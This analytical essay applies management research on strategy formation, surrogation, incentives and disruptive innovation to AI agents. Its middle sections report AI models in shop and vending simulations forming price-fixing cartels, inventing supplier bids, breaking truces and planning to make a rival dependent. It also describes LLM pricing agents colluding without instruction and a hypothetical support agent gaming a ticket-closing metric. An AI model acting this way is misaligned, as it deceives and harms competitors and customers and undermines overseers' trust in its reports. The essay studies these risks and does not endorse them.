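Human review can limit the damage from bad AI advice only if reviewers notice it. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) describes a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants worked with GPT-4. The consultants did tasks within the model's abilities faster and better with its help, but on a managerial task outside those abilities, those who had its help were correct less often. They were professionals with strong reasons to get the answer right, so the result suggests that reviewers may also miss bad advice, although GPT-4 is now an old model.

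*Beyond Black Boxes* reports a randomised experiment in which 976 managers worked on a strategic problem with no AI, with GPT-4o, or with a system of three AI assistants built to guide them through forming and testing a theory. On average, GPT-4o modestly improved the expert-rated quality of their work, but the purpose-built system did not. Both made managers more confident. With the purpose-built system, experienced managers produced better work without becoming overconfident, while highly educated managers became more confident but did not produce better work.

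Neither experiment measured how often an approver would catch bad proposals, because neither asked people to approve or reject a mix of good and bad finished proposals. The experiments do suggest a problem that Aghion and Tirole's model leaves out, since the uninformed principal in that model knows she is uninformed. A manager whose confidence has risen faster than her understanding may believe she is making her own choice when she is accepting the system's.

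People can also trust an algorithm too little. *Beyond Black Boxes* cites earlier research in which users abandoned an algorithm after seeing it make small mistakes, even though their own judgement was worse. They did this much less often when they could adjust its recommendations slightly.

Holmström argues that excessive reliance comes more from how a firm organises work than from careless individuals. Suppose an AI agent drafts replies to billing enquiries and a clerk edits and sends them. The firm then adds a button that sends the draft with one click and sets a target for replies per hour. Checking a draft now takes longer than sending it, and colleagues later in the process may assume that someone has already checked it. The clerk's formal authority hasn't changed, but E has probably fallen a lot.

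### What an approver can still control

A manager can decide how to review proposals. She could read 50 out of every 1,000 carefully instead of skimming them all, which should help her find serious mistakes but won't reliably reveal a small bias. If a buying agent chooses small machines 53 per cent of the time when it should choose them half the time, a sample of 50 purchases will contain 26 or 27 small machines on average instead of 25, while chance alone typically shifts the count by three or four. In 10,000 purchases, the same bias produces about 300 extra small machines, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 50. To find the bias, she has to count all the purchases by machine size. This takes little work because the firm already records them, but somebody has to think of doing it.

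She can also refuse to approve anything until she has seen alternatives. If the packaging group's committee had asked for the cheapest way to end the late deliveries, the plastic extension would have come up again. According to Rogelberg, the trendslop researchers recommend using language models to generate alternatives and find blind spots. But three options from one model may lean the same way, so at least one should come from another source. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal who fears a project is harmful can withhold approval until the agent provides verifiable evidence that it is not. This gives her some influence even when she has found out nothing herself.

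Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes that a firm keep a separate, independently validated recommendation and blend it with the AI's. If an AI agent wants to spend 80 per cent of the budget on small machines, the firm's own method suggests 50 per cent, and the firm gives the agent's proposal a weight of a quarter, it spends 57.5 per cent. In Dixon's simulations, a policy that kept adjusting the weight as evidence came in did best overall, but when the AI was consistently poor, moving straight back towards the firm's own method did better. Under either policy, the firm has to keep paying for its own method, which uses up some of the savings from delegation.

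The approver has most influence if she limits the agent's options before it starts. She may know too little to choose the best machine but enough to exclude those she would regret buying. Such limits are a simple case of what management scholars call a boundary system. Aghion and Tirole mention rules that restrict a subordinate's options as one way to bring his choices closer to the principal's wishes. If such limits raised α from 0.3 to 0.9 in the second column of the table, her expected gain would rise from €32,100 to €86,200, even though she would still accept the agent's choice nine times out of ten.

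But a menu can include only the options its author has thought of. In January the espresso firm's managing director would have listed machines suitable for hotels, and an agent limited to that list would not have bought the 60 used machines that went to small cafés.

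## Do AI agents start new strategies or only carry out given ones?

The espresso firm's service manager started its rental business by repairing four old machines and renting them out without being asked. Whether an AI agent in his job could do the same depends on the agent and on what counts as starting a business. Burgelman's research on new ventures helps define that.

Burgelman (1983), in *A Model of the Interaction of Strategic Behavior, Corporate Context*, argued that a company's current strategy induces some of what its people do, while changes in the strategy follow autonomous initiatives. These initiatives start below top management and outside the current strategy, as Intel's microprocessor did.

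### How a venture becomes official

Burgelman drew this distinction from fieldwork in the 1970s at a large, diversified American company with a division for turning its research into new businesses. He followed six ventures, some successful and some not, for almost a year and reconstructed their histories.

A venture typically began when someone in research or business development connected a technical possibility with a customer's need. A product champion turned the idea into a project and pushed for the resources to try it. A more senior manager then worked out what the venture could mean for the whole company and argued for it to top managers. If they were persuaded, they amended the official strategy to include a business the company already had. Burgelman (2015) recalls in *My Own Book Review* that these activities did not fit Bower's three processes, so he added a fourth, "strategic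 context determination", for the work of persuading top managers to change the strategy.

Even the venture division came about partly this way. The company set it up after ventures had appeared in several other divisions and before top managers had stated any strategy of diversifying.

Whether an initiative is induced or autonomous doesn't depend on its size. A new microprocessor costs Intel hundreds of millions of dollars to develop and billions in factories, but Burgelman counts it as induced because Intel knows how to do it. Autonomous ventures usually start small, in work that the company isn't sure it can do well. The champion of such a venture usually intends to build the business, so the resulting strategy is emergent only from the company's point of view.

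Burgelman's *Corporate Entrepreneurship and Strategic Management* describes top managers' critical contribution as recognising strategies that come from below, rather than planning them. But *Raising Radicals*, a study of 136 internal ventures at large American firms, found that champions at the top also produced innovative ventures.

### Why some initiatives vanish

Burgelman's account does not explain why some autonomous projects change a company's strategy while others disappear. Mirabeau (2009), in *From Autonomous Strategic Behaviour to Emergent Strategy*, studied this in the customer-support organisation of a large telecommunications company between 1997 and 2006. He tracked the categories its managers used to describe their strategy, and classed a project as autonomous if it clashed with those categories when it began.

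Five of the seven autonomous projects became emergent strategy, and 15 of the 17 induced projects lasted. Mirabeau calls this comparison inconclusive. If one more autonomous project had survived, the two failure rates would have been almost equal. His evidence on how projects survived is more useful.

One manager wanted the call centre to answer in more than one language. His director refused to fund it, seeing it as an expensive exception for a few customers. The manager got staff at a regional call centre to write the Spanish version, then presented the project as a standard for every region so that it fitted what the company already wanted. A committee accepted it, and the company made it routine by hiring bilingual operators and setting new targets.

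By contrast, a team of "customer advocates" failed. Two customers were willing to pay for its service, but another department never issued the order code needed to bill them, and the team was vulnerable when job cuts came. The other failure was an attempt to move support for optical products to India. Other product groups were building a centre in Turkey, and someone higher up cancelled the Indian project before its manager had made a case for it.

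Both failed projects started work before seeking wide support. A successful project, which passed customers' calls between time zones, did the same, but its director had money he could spend at his own discretion and soon had results to show. Mirabeau and Maguire (2013) published the resulting model under the same title. The model is based on a single company, and the persuasion it describes may matter less in a firm where one owner decides everything.

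### Two views of an agent's initiative

One can argue that AI agents are capable only of induced behaviour. An agent works towards an objective it was given, and it has no career that would benefit if a project survived. Six of Mirabeau's seven autonomous projects ran into trouble over money, and people with a stake in them kept looking for another way. An agent that is refused may record the refusal and go on to its next task. On this view, anything new in its work comes from its instructions or from the people it deals with.

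The opposing argument is that an agent told only to make a profit still has strategic choices to make, such as what to sell and how to treat competitors. Also, Burgelman's definition concerns where an initiative starts and whether it fits the strategy. Ambition may explain why people persist with autonomous projects, but it isn't part of the definition.

But if an objective is vague enough, everything an agent does to pursue it counts as induced. If the espresso firm's whole strategy is to make money, an agent that took it into property would only be carrying out that strategy, because any profitable venture would fit it. Calling the move induced would obscure who chose the new business.

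A more useful question is what the agent changed. Suppose a firm that has only ever sold espresso machines tells an agent to get them into small cafés. If the agent cuts prices, it has found a new means to the goal. If it rents machines out, it has added a new line of business. If it turns small cafés away because hotels pay sooner, it is pursuing a different goal.

### Tungsten cubes in an office shop

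Anthropic's *Project Vend* tested an agent on a tiny real business. For about a month in 2025, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Anthropic told Claudius to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Anthropic also said it could sell more unusual things than snacks and drinks.

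An employee asked, half-jokingly, for a cube of tungsten, a very dense metal. Other employees wanted metal too, and Claudius began selling what it later called "specialty metal items". When someone suggested taking orders in advance, it announced a "Custom Concierge" service to the staff. Within a month, the shop had a new product line and a new service. Customers had suggested them and the instructions allowed them, but no manager at Anthropic had planned them.

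Claudius took less initiative with some other opportunities. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also priced metal cubes below cost and gave a discount to almost anyone who argued for one, and the shop lost money.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which newer models had better tools and firmer procedures, and weeks with losses largely ended. Anthropic added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to set targets for Claudius, so one AI agent was now writing part of another's structural context. In one message, Seymour Cash reserved all financial decisions for itself and banned margins below 50 per cent.

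The two agents nearly entered another line of business when an employee proposed fixing a price for onions to be delivered in January. Seymour Cash drew up terms for 400 pounds and suggested the same approach for other bulk goods. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. The idea again came from a customer, although the agent was ready to extend it.

People made most of the larger changes. Anthropic opened shops in New York and London because employees there wanted them, and it created a separate agent to sell custom clothing and other branded goods. The metal cube business began when the agent at the office shop treated a customer's joke as demand. After losses in the first phase, Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the project, bought a laser engraving machine to put logos on cubes itself, and some types became profitable. In Burgelman's company, too, a business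 could start in daily operations and later win investment from above. At the office shop, however, the agent supplied only the step between a customer's idea and an investment that people decided on.

Claudius could also take that step without the support that Mirabeau's managers had to find. It could announce a service and take orders the same day, although in the second phase it still needed a person's approval to buy anything. Its initiatives were therefore easy to start and to drop. In the first phase, it announced a plan to abolish discount codes but was offering them again within days.

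These shops were very small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports seven vending machines, six models and a little over $14,000 in total sales. Anthropic's employees also enjoyed testing the agent, and customers of an ordinary shop would probably make fewer unusual requests, such as for metal cubes.

### Rivals in a simulated market

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulation allows a fairer comparison between models. In its second version, according to Epoch AI, an agent runs a vending-machine business for a simulated year, dealing with difficult suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The agent's score is its final balance, averaged over five runs. The news site Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and averaged just over $8,000 in February 2026. The Japanese news site TechFeed reported $11,182 for Claude Opus 5 in July.

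In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can e-mail, trade with and pay one another. They are instructed to do whatever it takes to maximise their balance, but not how to treat rivals. Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices and steered competitors towards expensive suppliers. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 took part in fewer cartels, showed no deceptive or power-seeking conduct, and earned less.

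That conduct soon reappeared in another Claude model, Fable 5. In one run described in Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the model planned to make a competitor its wholesale customer, "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". It also formed price-fixing cartels in nine of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

In July, Opus 5 competed with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and broke truces. TechFeed, which summarises other press reports, adds that Opus 5 went into wholesaling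 without being told to. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Wholesaling is a new line of business for a vending machine operator, and the agent appears to have thought of it without a customer's suggestion. It is therefore stronger evidence of initiative than the metal cubes, but weaker evidence about real firms. As TechRepublic notes, a simulation doesn't prove that Opus 5 would act this way in a live business. An agent may treat the simulated year as a game, and the instruction to do whatever it takes encourages ruthlessness. People playing a business game under the same instruction might well fix prices too. According to AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs has begun to use the operating histories of its real cafés and shops as repeatable tests, which may narrow the gap between simulations and real businesses.

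When models receive the same instructions, the wording cannot explain differences in their behavior. When Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 competed in the Arena, only Fable 5 initiated price collusion. A firm that replaced Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 might therefore change how it treated suppliers and competitors without changing its instructions, and its managers might see the switch as a software update.

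### Prices without a plan

Software can also develop a policy towards rivals without a plan. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated markets in which simple learning programs set prices. Each program tried different prices, recorded the profits and gradually learned to favour the price that had earned the most after a given set of previous prices. The programs could not communicate and were not instructed to cooperate, but they still settled on prices well above the competitive level.

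The researchers measured profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the competitive level, to 100 per cent, what a monopolist would earn. In their main simulations with two firms, profits were typically between 70 and 90 per cent on this scale. For example, if two shops would each earn €100 a day in ordinary competition and €150 by pricing like a monopolist, 80 per cent means that each earns €140.

Prices stayed high because of how the programs responded to a price cut. When the researchers forced one program to charge less, the other cut its price too, and both then raised their prices again over several rounds. In the example, a shop that undercuts its rival might earn €180 for one day. If the rival then retaliates and both earn €100 for the next five days, the first shop gains €40 and loses €200. Programs that have learned this have little to gain from undercutting, although nobody instructed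 them to avoid competition. However, the simulated programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn it, and few real shops could wait that long.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for a similar effect at German petrol stations in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. Pricing software became widely available there in 2017. The researchers did not know which stations used it, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both adopted the software. The increase was about 28 per cent in an early version of the study. Margins did not rise at stations without a local competitor. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because software that only estimated demand better should have raised margins at isolated stations too. But the researchers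 could not inspect the software, so they could not tell whether the programs had learned to compete less on price or a person had designed them to.

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high prices went, and their written plans referred to avoiding price wars.

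High prices of this kind are a new means to a given goal, profit. They are hardly autonomous behaviour in Burgelman's sense, because nobody proposes or argues for them, but they can still be an emergent strategy. A firm that set its software to increase profits may have stopped competing on price, and its leaders may not know this until a competition authority tells them.

### Has an agent changed its goal?

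None of the agents in these tests clearly replaced the goal it was given. The cartels, the invented bids and the move into wholesaling were all ways to increase the final balance. Claudius's generosity is a better candidate for a replaced goal. Claudius was told to make a profit, but for much of the first phase it acted as if pleasing the current customer mattered more.

Anthropic suspects that this came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions more like a friend than a trader. If so, Claudius already had a tendency that competed with its instructions, rather than adopting a new goal while running the shop.

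Appointing Seymour Cash was partly an attempt to correct this, but it ran on the same underlying model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent after it arrived. However, while it refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently, it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, each of which cost the shop the full price of a sale.

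## What happens when a performance measure is taken for the strategy?

Claudius lost money partly because it followed Anthropic's goal too loosely. People often make the opposite mistake and follow a measure so closely that they forget its purpose. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation*. Managers who surrogate treat a performance measure as the strategy itself, even though it represents the strategy imperfectly.

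Suppose the espresso firm wants cafés to be able to rely on its machines, and measures this by counting how many faults its technicians visit within a day. A service manager is surrogating if he comes to believe that reliability means quick visits, and sends technicians out without spare parts so that they arrive in time. A technician who logs a phone call as a visit is gaming the measure, because he knows he has repaired nothing. Explaining the strategy again might help the manager, but it would not change what the technician does.

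Both of them make the count a worse guide to the state of the machines, as Goodhart's law predicts. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Don’t Let Metrics Critics Undermine Your Business* gives the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The law applies whether the people using the measure are confused or dishonest.

### What makes people surrogate

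Choi and colleagues explain surrogation as a case of attribute substitution, the psychologists' term for answering an easier question in place of a hard one. For example, managers might check whether a survey score went up instead of judging whether customers trust the firm, which is harder. In two experiments, participants surrogated more when their pay depended on a single measure of the strategy than when it depended on several, probably because people who see several measures are more aware that no single number captures the strategy.

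Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2013), in *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, found that people who helped choose the strategy were less prone to mistake the performance measure for it (surrogation). To the researchers' surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no difference. Briefing staff on the strategy may therefore do little to reduce surrogation.

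Removing the bonus may not prevent surrogation either. A later experiment, *Surrogation*, found that the mere presence of a measure led managers to surrogate even when they weren't paid for it, and that avoiding surrogation took more mental effort than surrogating. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* is consistent with this. It found that brain regions that respond more to concrete words than to abstract ones also responded more to phrases about measures than to phrases about strategy. *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (Wang, Cheng and Chang, 2023) found that managers working on product innovation surrogated less when the measurement system was flexible.

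These experiments show which arrangements produce more surrogation, but not how much occurs in firms where people use a measure for years. Staff in those firms also hear customers complain, which could weaken surrogation. But years of working with a measure that decides promotions could just as well strengthen it.

### Wells Fargo

The American bank Wells Fargo said it wanted long relationships with its customers, and it tracked those relationships by counting cross-sales, the extra products it sold to people who already had an account. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee reported that the average retail customer ended up with almost six products.

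Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the board's independent directors, describes scorecards, updated daily, that compared each employee's sales with the plan. People inside the bank called the targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. In early 2012, a branch banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn an extra $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn an extra $800. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs if they missed the targets.

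According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Fines Wells Fargo $100 Million*, Wells Fargo estimated in its own analysis that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and applied for about 565,000 credit cards that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 people over such practices. It paid $185 million in penalties in 2016, and in 2020 agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations.

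The bank had a second measure, the share of new accounts into which customers put more than a trivial sum. This funding rate fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. From 2010, district managers risked losing part of their bonus if their rate was too low. The head of the Arizona branches told one district manager to stay above 87.5 per cent, but also warned of the "opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts". Some employees moved a customer's money from an old account to a new one so that the new one looked funded. A second measure may make people less likely to confuse a number with the strategy, but it won't stop people who manipulate the numbers deliberately.

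### Confusion or pressure?

Michael Harris and Bill Tayler argue that Wells Fargo is a case of surrogation, in an article that the NZ Herald published in condensed form. In their view the bank never had a cross-selling strategy. It had a strategy of long-term relationships and a cross-selling metric, and its pursuit of the metric destroyed many of the relationships. (Tayler is one of the three researchers who named surrogation, so he had some reason to look for it.)

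This doesn't fit what happened in the branches. Employees forged signatures and changed customers' contact details to keep them from finding out about the accounts, according to the US Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*. People at the bank called such practices "gaming". Someone who hides an account from a customer doesn't believe she is building a relationship with him. Employees who broke the rules mostly blamed pressure to sell rather than bonuses. An internal investigation in 2004, quoted by Shared Assessments, had already concluded that staff felt they could not meet their goals without gaming the system.

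Surrogation is more plausible among the leaders of the retail division. They accepted low-quality accounts as a by-product of selling, and feared that stricter standards would reduce sales. But they had known about the gaming since 2002. Carrie Tolstedt, who later ran the division, wrote in 2004 that cross-selling needed the right incentives and other measures to maintain its quality, so at that time she could distinguish the number from its purpose. She declined to be interviewed for the directors' investigation, and it is hard to establish what she believed later. Leaders whose reputations depend on a number can defend it without being confused about it. They may also be presenting it to people outside the firm. The SEC's *Wells Fargo to Pay $500 Million for Misleading Investors* (2020) found that the bank kept promoting the cross-selling figure to investors although unused and unauthorised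 accounts had inflated it.

An MIT Sloan Management Review article argues that critics blame metrics for the failures of the people who set them, and compares this to blaming speedometers for drunk driving. The Wells Fargo case partly supports this, since the bank's leaders kept the targets despite repeated warnings. But the measure also had effects they did not intend. The bank said it intended to start from what customers needed, but its realised strategy was to sell in volume, often regardless of need.

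### When part of the job can't be measured

An AI system can have the same effect without mistaking the measure for the strategy, because its instructions may contain only the measure. Intel's production managers, who worked from margin per wafer, were in a similar position. Economists studied this problem in human work long before firms had AI agents.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides his attention among several tasks. In one example, a builder is renovating a house, and the owner can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. Without a bonus, the builder will work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how he divides them, so the owner can ask him to spend some on each task. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent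 on detail, so he spends all his time on speed.

Suppose the value of the job in thousands of euros is √(hours on speed × hours on detail). Twenty hours on each make it worth €20,000. If a bonus for speed gets the builder to work 50 hours, all on speed, the job is worth nothing. The owner should therefore pay a fixed fee, even though speed is valuable and easy to measure.

This result depends on two strong assumptions: that time spent on one task comes entirely at the expense of the other, and that the unmeasured task is indispensable. If doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus does less harm and may help both. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first can't draw attention away from the second person's work.

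An AI agent has no wage, but a target in its instructions, or the score a developer uses to train it, can act like a bonus. The agent can also work on many things at once, so its attention may not be scarce. But it still uses limited money, staff time and customer patience.

### A support desk after one year

A hypothetical company sells till software to shops and wants to be known for its support. Each month customers report 3,000 new problems. A written reply solves 1,800 of them, and each of the other 1,200 needs an hour of a technician's time. The company has an AI agent handle the tickets and tells it to close as many as possible. The agent can pass a ticket to a technician, who solves the problem and closes it, or close it at once with a reply. Of the customers whose problem a reply doesn't solve, half open a new ticket the next month and half give up.

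At first the agent hands off every difficult ticket. Then it answers some itself, finds that more tickets get closed, and starts answering more of them. The table shows one month from each quarter, after the number of returning tickets has settled.

| Quarter | Difficult tickets passed to technicians | Tickets closed | Technician hours | Problems customers give up on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 3,000 | 1,200 | 0 |
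| 2 | 75% | 3,171 | 1,029 | 171 |
| 3 | 50% | 3,400 | 800 | 400 |
| 4 | 25% | 3,720 | 480 | 720 |

The agent's score has risen by 24 per cent, entirely because customers keep writing about problems the desk failed to solve. The technicians solve 60 per cent fewer problems. The finance director sees 720 unused technician hours a month and cuts jobs. Shops with complicated systems leave. The ones that stay have simple needs and compare prices, so the salespeople stop talking about support and start offering discounts. After a year, the company competes on price, a strategy that might be profitable but that none of its leaders chose.

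A manager who looked at returning tickets would notice the problem. But if she penalised the agent for them, it could improve its score by making the contact form harder to find, so that more customers gave up. Her second measure would then have failed in much the same way as Wells Fargo's funding rate.

### Objectives that leave something out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designing an AI system to drafting a contract, because in both cases it is hard to put everything one wants into workable terms. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calculates how much harm the omissions can do. In its model, a person values L features of the world, but the AI system's objective includes only a smaller number, J, of them. Resources are limited, so more of one feature eventually means less of another.

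They prove that if the system settles on a final state, every feature omitted from its objective will have fallen to its lowest possible level. If one had not, the system could still trade a little of it for something that counts towards the objective.

Suppose a company values speed, sales, staff knowledge and customers' trust equally, and can reach any combination of scores whose squares add up to no more than 100. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formula in an example about recommending content.) The company starts with 2 each for speed and sales and about 6.8 each for knowledge and trust, a total of 17.6. A system built to raise speed and sales may help at first. When all four scores reach 5, the total is 20, the highest possible. But the system continues until speed and sales are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero, which lowers the total to 14.1. The system's own score,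 speed plus sales, rises throughout, from 4 to 10 to 14.1.

The loss in this example is limited because trust can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the result can be arbitrarily bad if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough, and if changing the world too far in any direction eventually becomes impossible or undesirable. Their theorem also assumes that the system pursues its objective as far as it can, so it doesn't apply when a firm uses an incomplete measure to make modest improvements.

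They also study what happens if the person can revise the objective at regular intervals. Each step can be an improvement if she always names the features that matter most to her at that point, and if the system doesn't waste resources and changes things slowly relative to how often she reviews it. A quarterly review might be enough for the support desk in the table, but not for an agent that made the whole change in a weekend.

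### Can an agent work out what a measure is for?

The AI system in this model has no connection to what the person values beyond its stated objective. This fairly describes a simple pricing program, but a language model can read the company's statement of purpose, and it has learned from a lot of text that people with broken tills want them fixed. An agent told to close tickets might infer, as a sensible new employee would, that the company doesn't want customers to give up.

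But what a model adds to its objective may not match the firm's strategy, as Claudius's generosity to customers showed.

Wells Fargo's employees also had a written purpose, to start with "what the customer needs", but thousands of them followed the scorecard instead. Many were afraid of losing their jobs. An AI agent presumably isn't, so a written purpose could influence it more. However, Choi and colleagues found that deliberating about a strategy wasn't enough to reduce surrogation in people, so reading about one may not be enough to reduce it in a model.

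The effect may depend on how the company uses the ticket count. If the count is only a line in the instructions, the agent can weigh it against the purpose. If a developer trains the agent by rewarding a high count, training will reinforce whatever closes tickets, even if that conflicts with the written purpose.

The company could test its own agent on 1,000 old tickets, giving one copy only the target and another copy the target plus two paragraphs on what support is for. If both copies send the same number of difficult tickets to technicians, and that number is too low, the two paragraphs aren't working. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

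## Does serving current customers starve new businesses of resources?

A firm can harm itself by serving its customers well, not only by neglecting them as the support desk did. *Customer Power, Strategic Investment, and the Failure of Leading Firms* (Christensen and Bower, 1996) examines makers of hard disk drives. The leading firms had money and technical skill, and they listened to their customers, but newcomers repeatedly overtook them.

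Building on Bower's account of how projects win approval, Christensen and Bower argued that sponsorship and money go to projects that powerful customers want, while projects for customers who don't exist yet get little of either. They did not blame leading firms' failures on blindness or weak engineering. AcaWiki's *Customer power, strategic investment, and the failure of leading firms* links their argument to resource dependence theory, which holds that the outsiders who supply an organisation's money and materials limit what it can do. In the *Harvard Business Review*, Bower and Christensen (1995) wrote that customers "wield extraordinary power in directing a company's investments".

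### Sustaining and disruptive technologies

The study drew on interviews with people in the industry and on *Disk/Trend Report*, a trade publication that recorded the drives each manufacturer sold. Few established firms or newcomers lasted long. According to Christensen's 1997 book *The Innovator's Dilemma*, 17 firms made disk drives in 1976, and by 1995 all but IBM had failed or been acquired. Of the 129 firms that entered later, 109 also failed.

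Christensen and Bower base their explanation on a distinction between two kinds of new technology. A sustaining technology improves a product in ways that a firm's main customers already value. For disk drives, this meant storing more data at a lower cost per megabyte, and established firms led these changes. A disruptive technology is worse by those standards at first, but appeals to other customers for different reasons, such as small size or a low price.

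When 8-inch drives appeared in the late 1970s, for example, mainframe makers didn't want them. They wanted more capacity for their money than the existing 14-inch drives gave them, and the 8-inch drives offered less. Makers of minicomputers, which were smaller machines, did want them. Shortform's *Case Studies in Innovation* reports that two-thirds of the 14-inch manufacturers never entered the 8-inch market, and that the rest entered two years after the start-ups. Their 8-inch drives worked as well as the start-ups', which suggests that engineering hadn't held them back.

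The small drives improved quickly, and after some years they stored enough for larger computers too. The newcomers could then take the established firms' customers. Christensen's 1993 history, *Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, describes how most of the integrated firms that founded the industry lost their place in it this way.

Smaller drives were not always disruptive, however. Conner Peripherals, which had grown by selling 3.5-inch drives, later took 95 per cent of the market for 2.5-inch drives, according to Shortform. Its customers made portable computers and wanted smaller drives, so the change was sustaining for Conner. Whether a technology is disruptive therefore depends on the firm and its customers.

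### How a project lost support

Seagate, the leading maker of 5.25-inch drives for desktop computers, went through the sequence of steps that Christensen and Bower found at several firms.

| Step | What happened at Seagate | Why it seemed sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers build the new product | They had working 3.5-inch prototypes in 1985 | A smaller drive was worth trying |
| Marketing staff show it to customers | Makers of desktop computers wanted 40 or 60 megabytes, and the prototypes held 20 | These were the customers Seagate knew |
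| Managers compare forecasts | They expected sales below $50 million a year, against about $300 million for a successful desktop drive | Few people were buying portable computers yet |
| The firm improves its existing product | Money and engineers went to better 5.25-inch drives | Customers were asking for them |
| A newcomer finds other customers | Conner sold 3.5-inch drives to makers of portable computers | It had no older drives to protect |
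| The established firm follows | Seagate started selling 3.5-inch drives in 1988 | Desktop makers now wanted them |

By the time Seagate's top managers rejected the project, the customers' reaction and the weak forecast had largely determined the outcome. The forecast was weak because the marketing staff had asked people who had no use for the drive. According to The Innovation Show's *Joseph L. Bower Clayton Christensen Tribute Disruptive Technologies*, a normal investment process makes it almost impossible to justify moving resources from known customers to a market that doesn't exist yet.

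The size of a firm also matters. A company with sales of €1 billion that wants to grow by 10 per cent needs €100 million in new sales, and even the whole of a €20 million market would supply only a fifth of that. For a start-up, a quarter of the same market, or €5 million in sales, would be a very good result.

Intel's production rule shifted resources to its new product because that product soon had the higher margin. Disruptive products, however, usually promise lower margins at first, so an AI agent that allocated resources by margin could build up one new business and starve another.

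### Were the established firms wrong to wait?

A firm may delay a new product just because it would take sales from the old one. Suppose a firm will earn €10 million from its old drive if nobody launches a new one. A new drive would cost €8 million to develop and bring in €12 million, but it would take €7 million from the old drive's earnings. A newcomer would gain €4 million by launching it. The established firm would end up with €7 million instead of €10 million, so it waits.

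Economists call this effect cannibalisation. A second effect, preemption, works against it. If the established firm expects a newcomer to launch the drive, waiting would leave it with only €3 million. Launching first would leave it with €7 million, provided that this keeps the newcomer out.

Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, modelled competition among disk-drive makers from 1981 to 1998 to measure these effects. In a 2013 draft of the paper, he estimated that cannibalisation explained at least 51 per cent of established firms' delay in innovating relative to newcomers. They lagged even though they had strong reasons to preempt rivals and could innovate at a substantially lower cost.

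This supports Christensen and Bower's claim that the established firms were capable of making the new drives. But it offers a different reason for the delay, because a firm worried about cannibalising its existing sales will hold back even if its customers have no influence over its projects. Igami inferred the reason from when firms acted, so his estimate can't show whether managers calculated the lost sales or just found that nobody would sponsor the project.

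### Does the pattern hold in other industries?

Christensen and Michael Raynor later applied the theory to dozens of industries. In *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015), Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh checked 77 of their examples. For each case, they asked at least one expert, such as a historian of the industry, about four elements of the theory, without mentioning disruption until the end of the conversation.

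| Element of the theory | Cases in which experts doubted it |
|---|---|
| Established firms were steadily improving their products | 24 (31%) |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 60 (78%) |
| Established firms were capable of responding | 30 (39%) |
| Established firms floundered because of the newcomer | 29 (38%) |

Only seven cases, or 9 per cent, had all four elements. This result is damaging, especially since Christensen and Raynor had chosen the examples themselves, but the test is strict. Experts accepted the second element in only 17 cases, so no more than 17 could have passed. If the four elements were unrelated, about four or five cases would have passed by chance.

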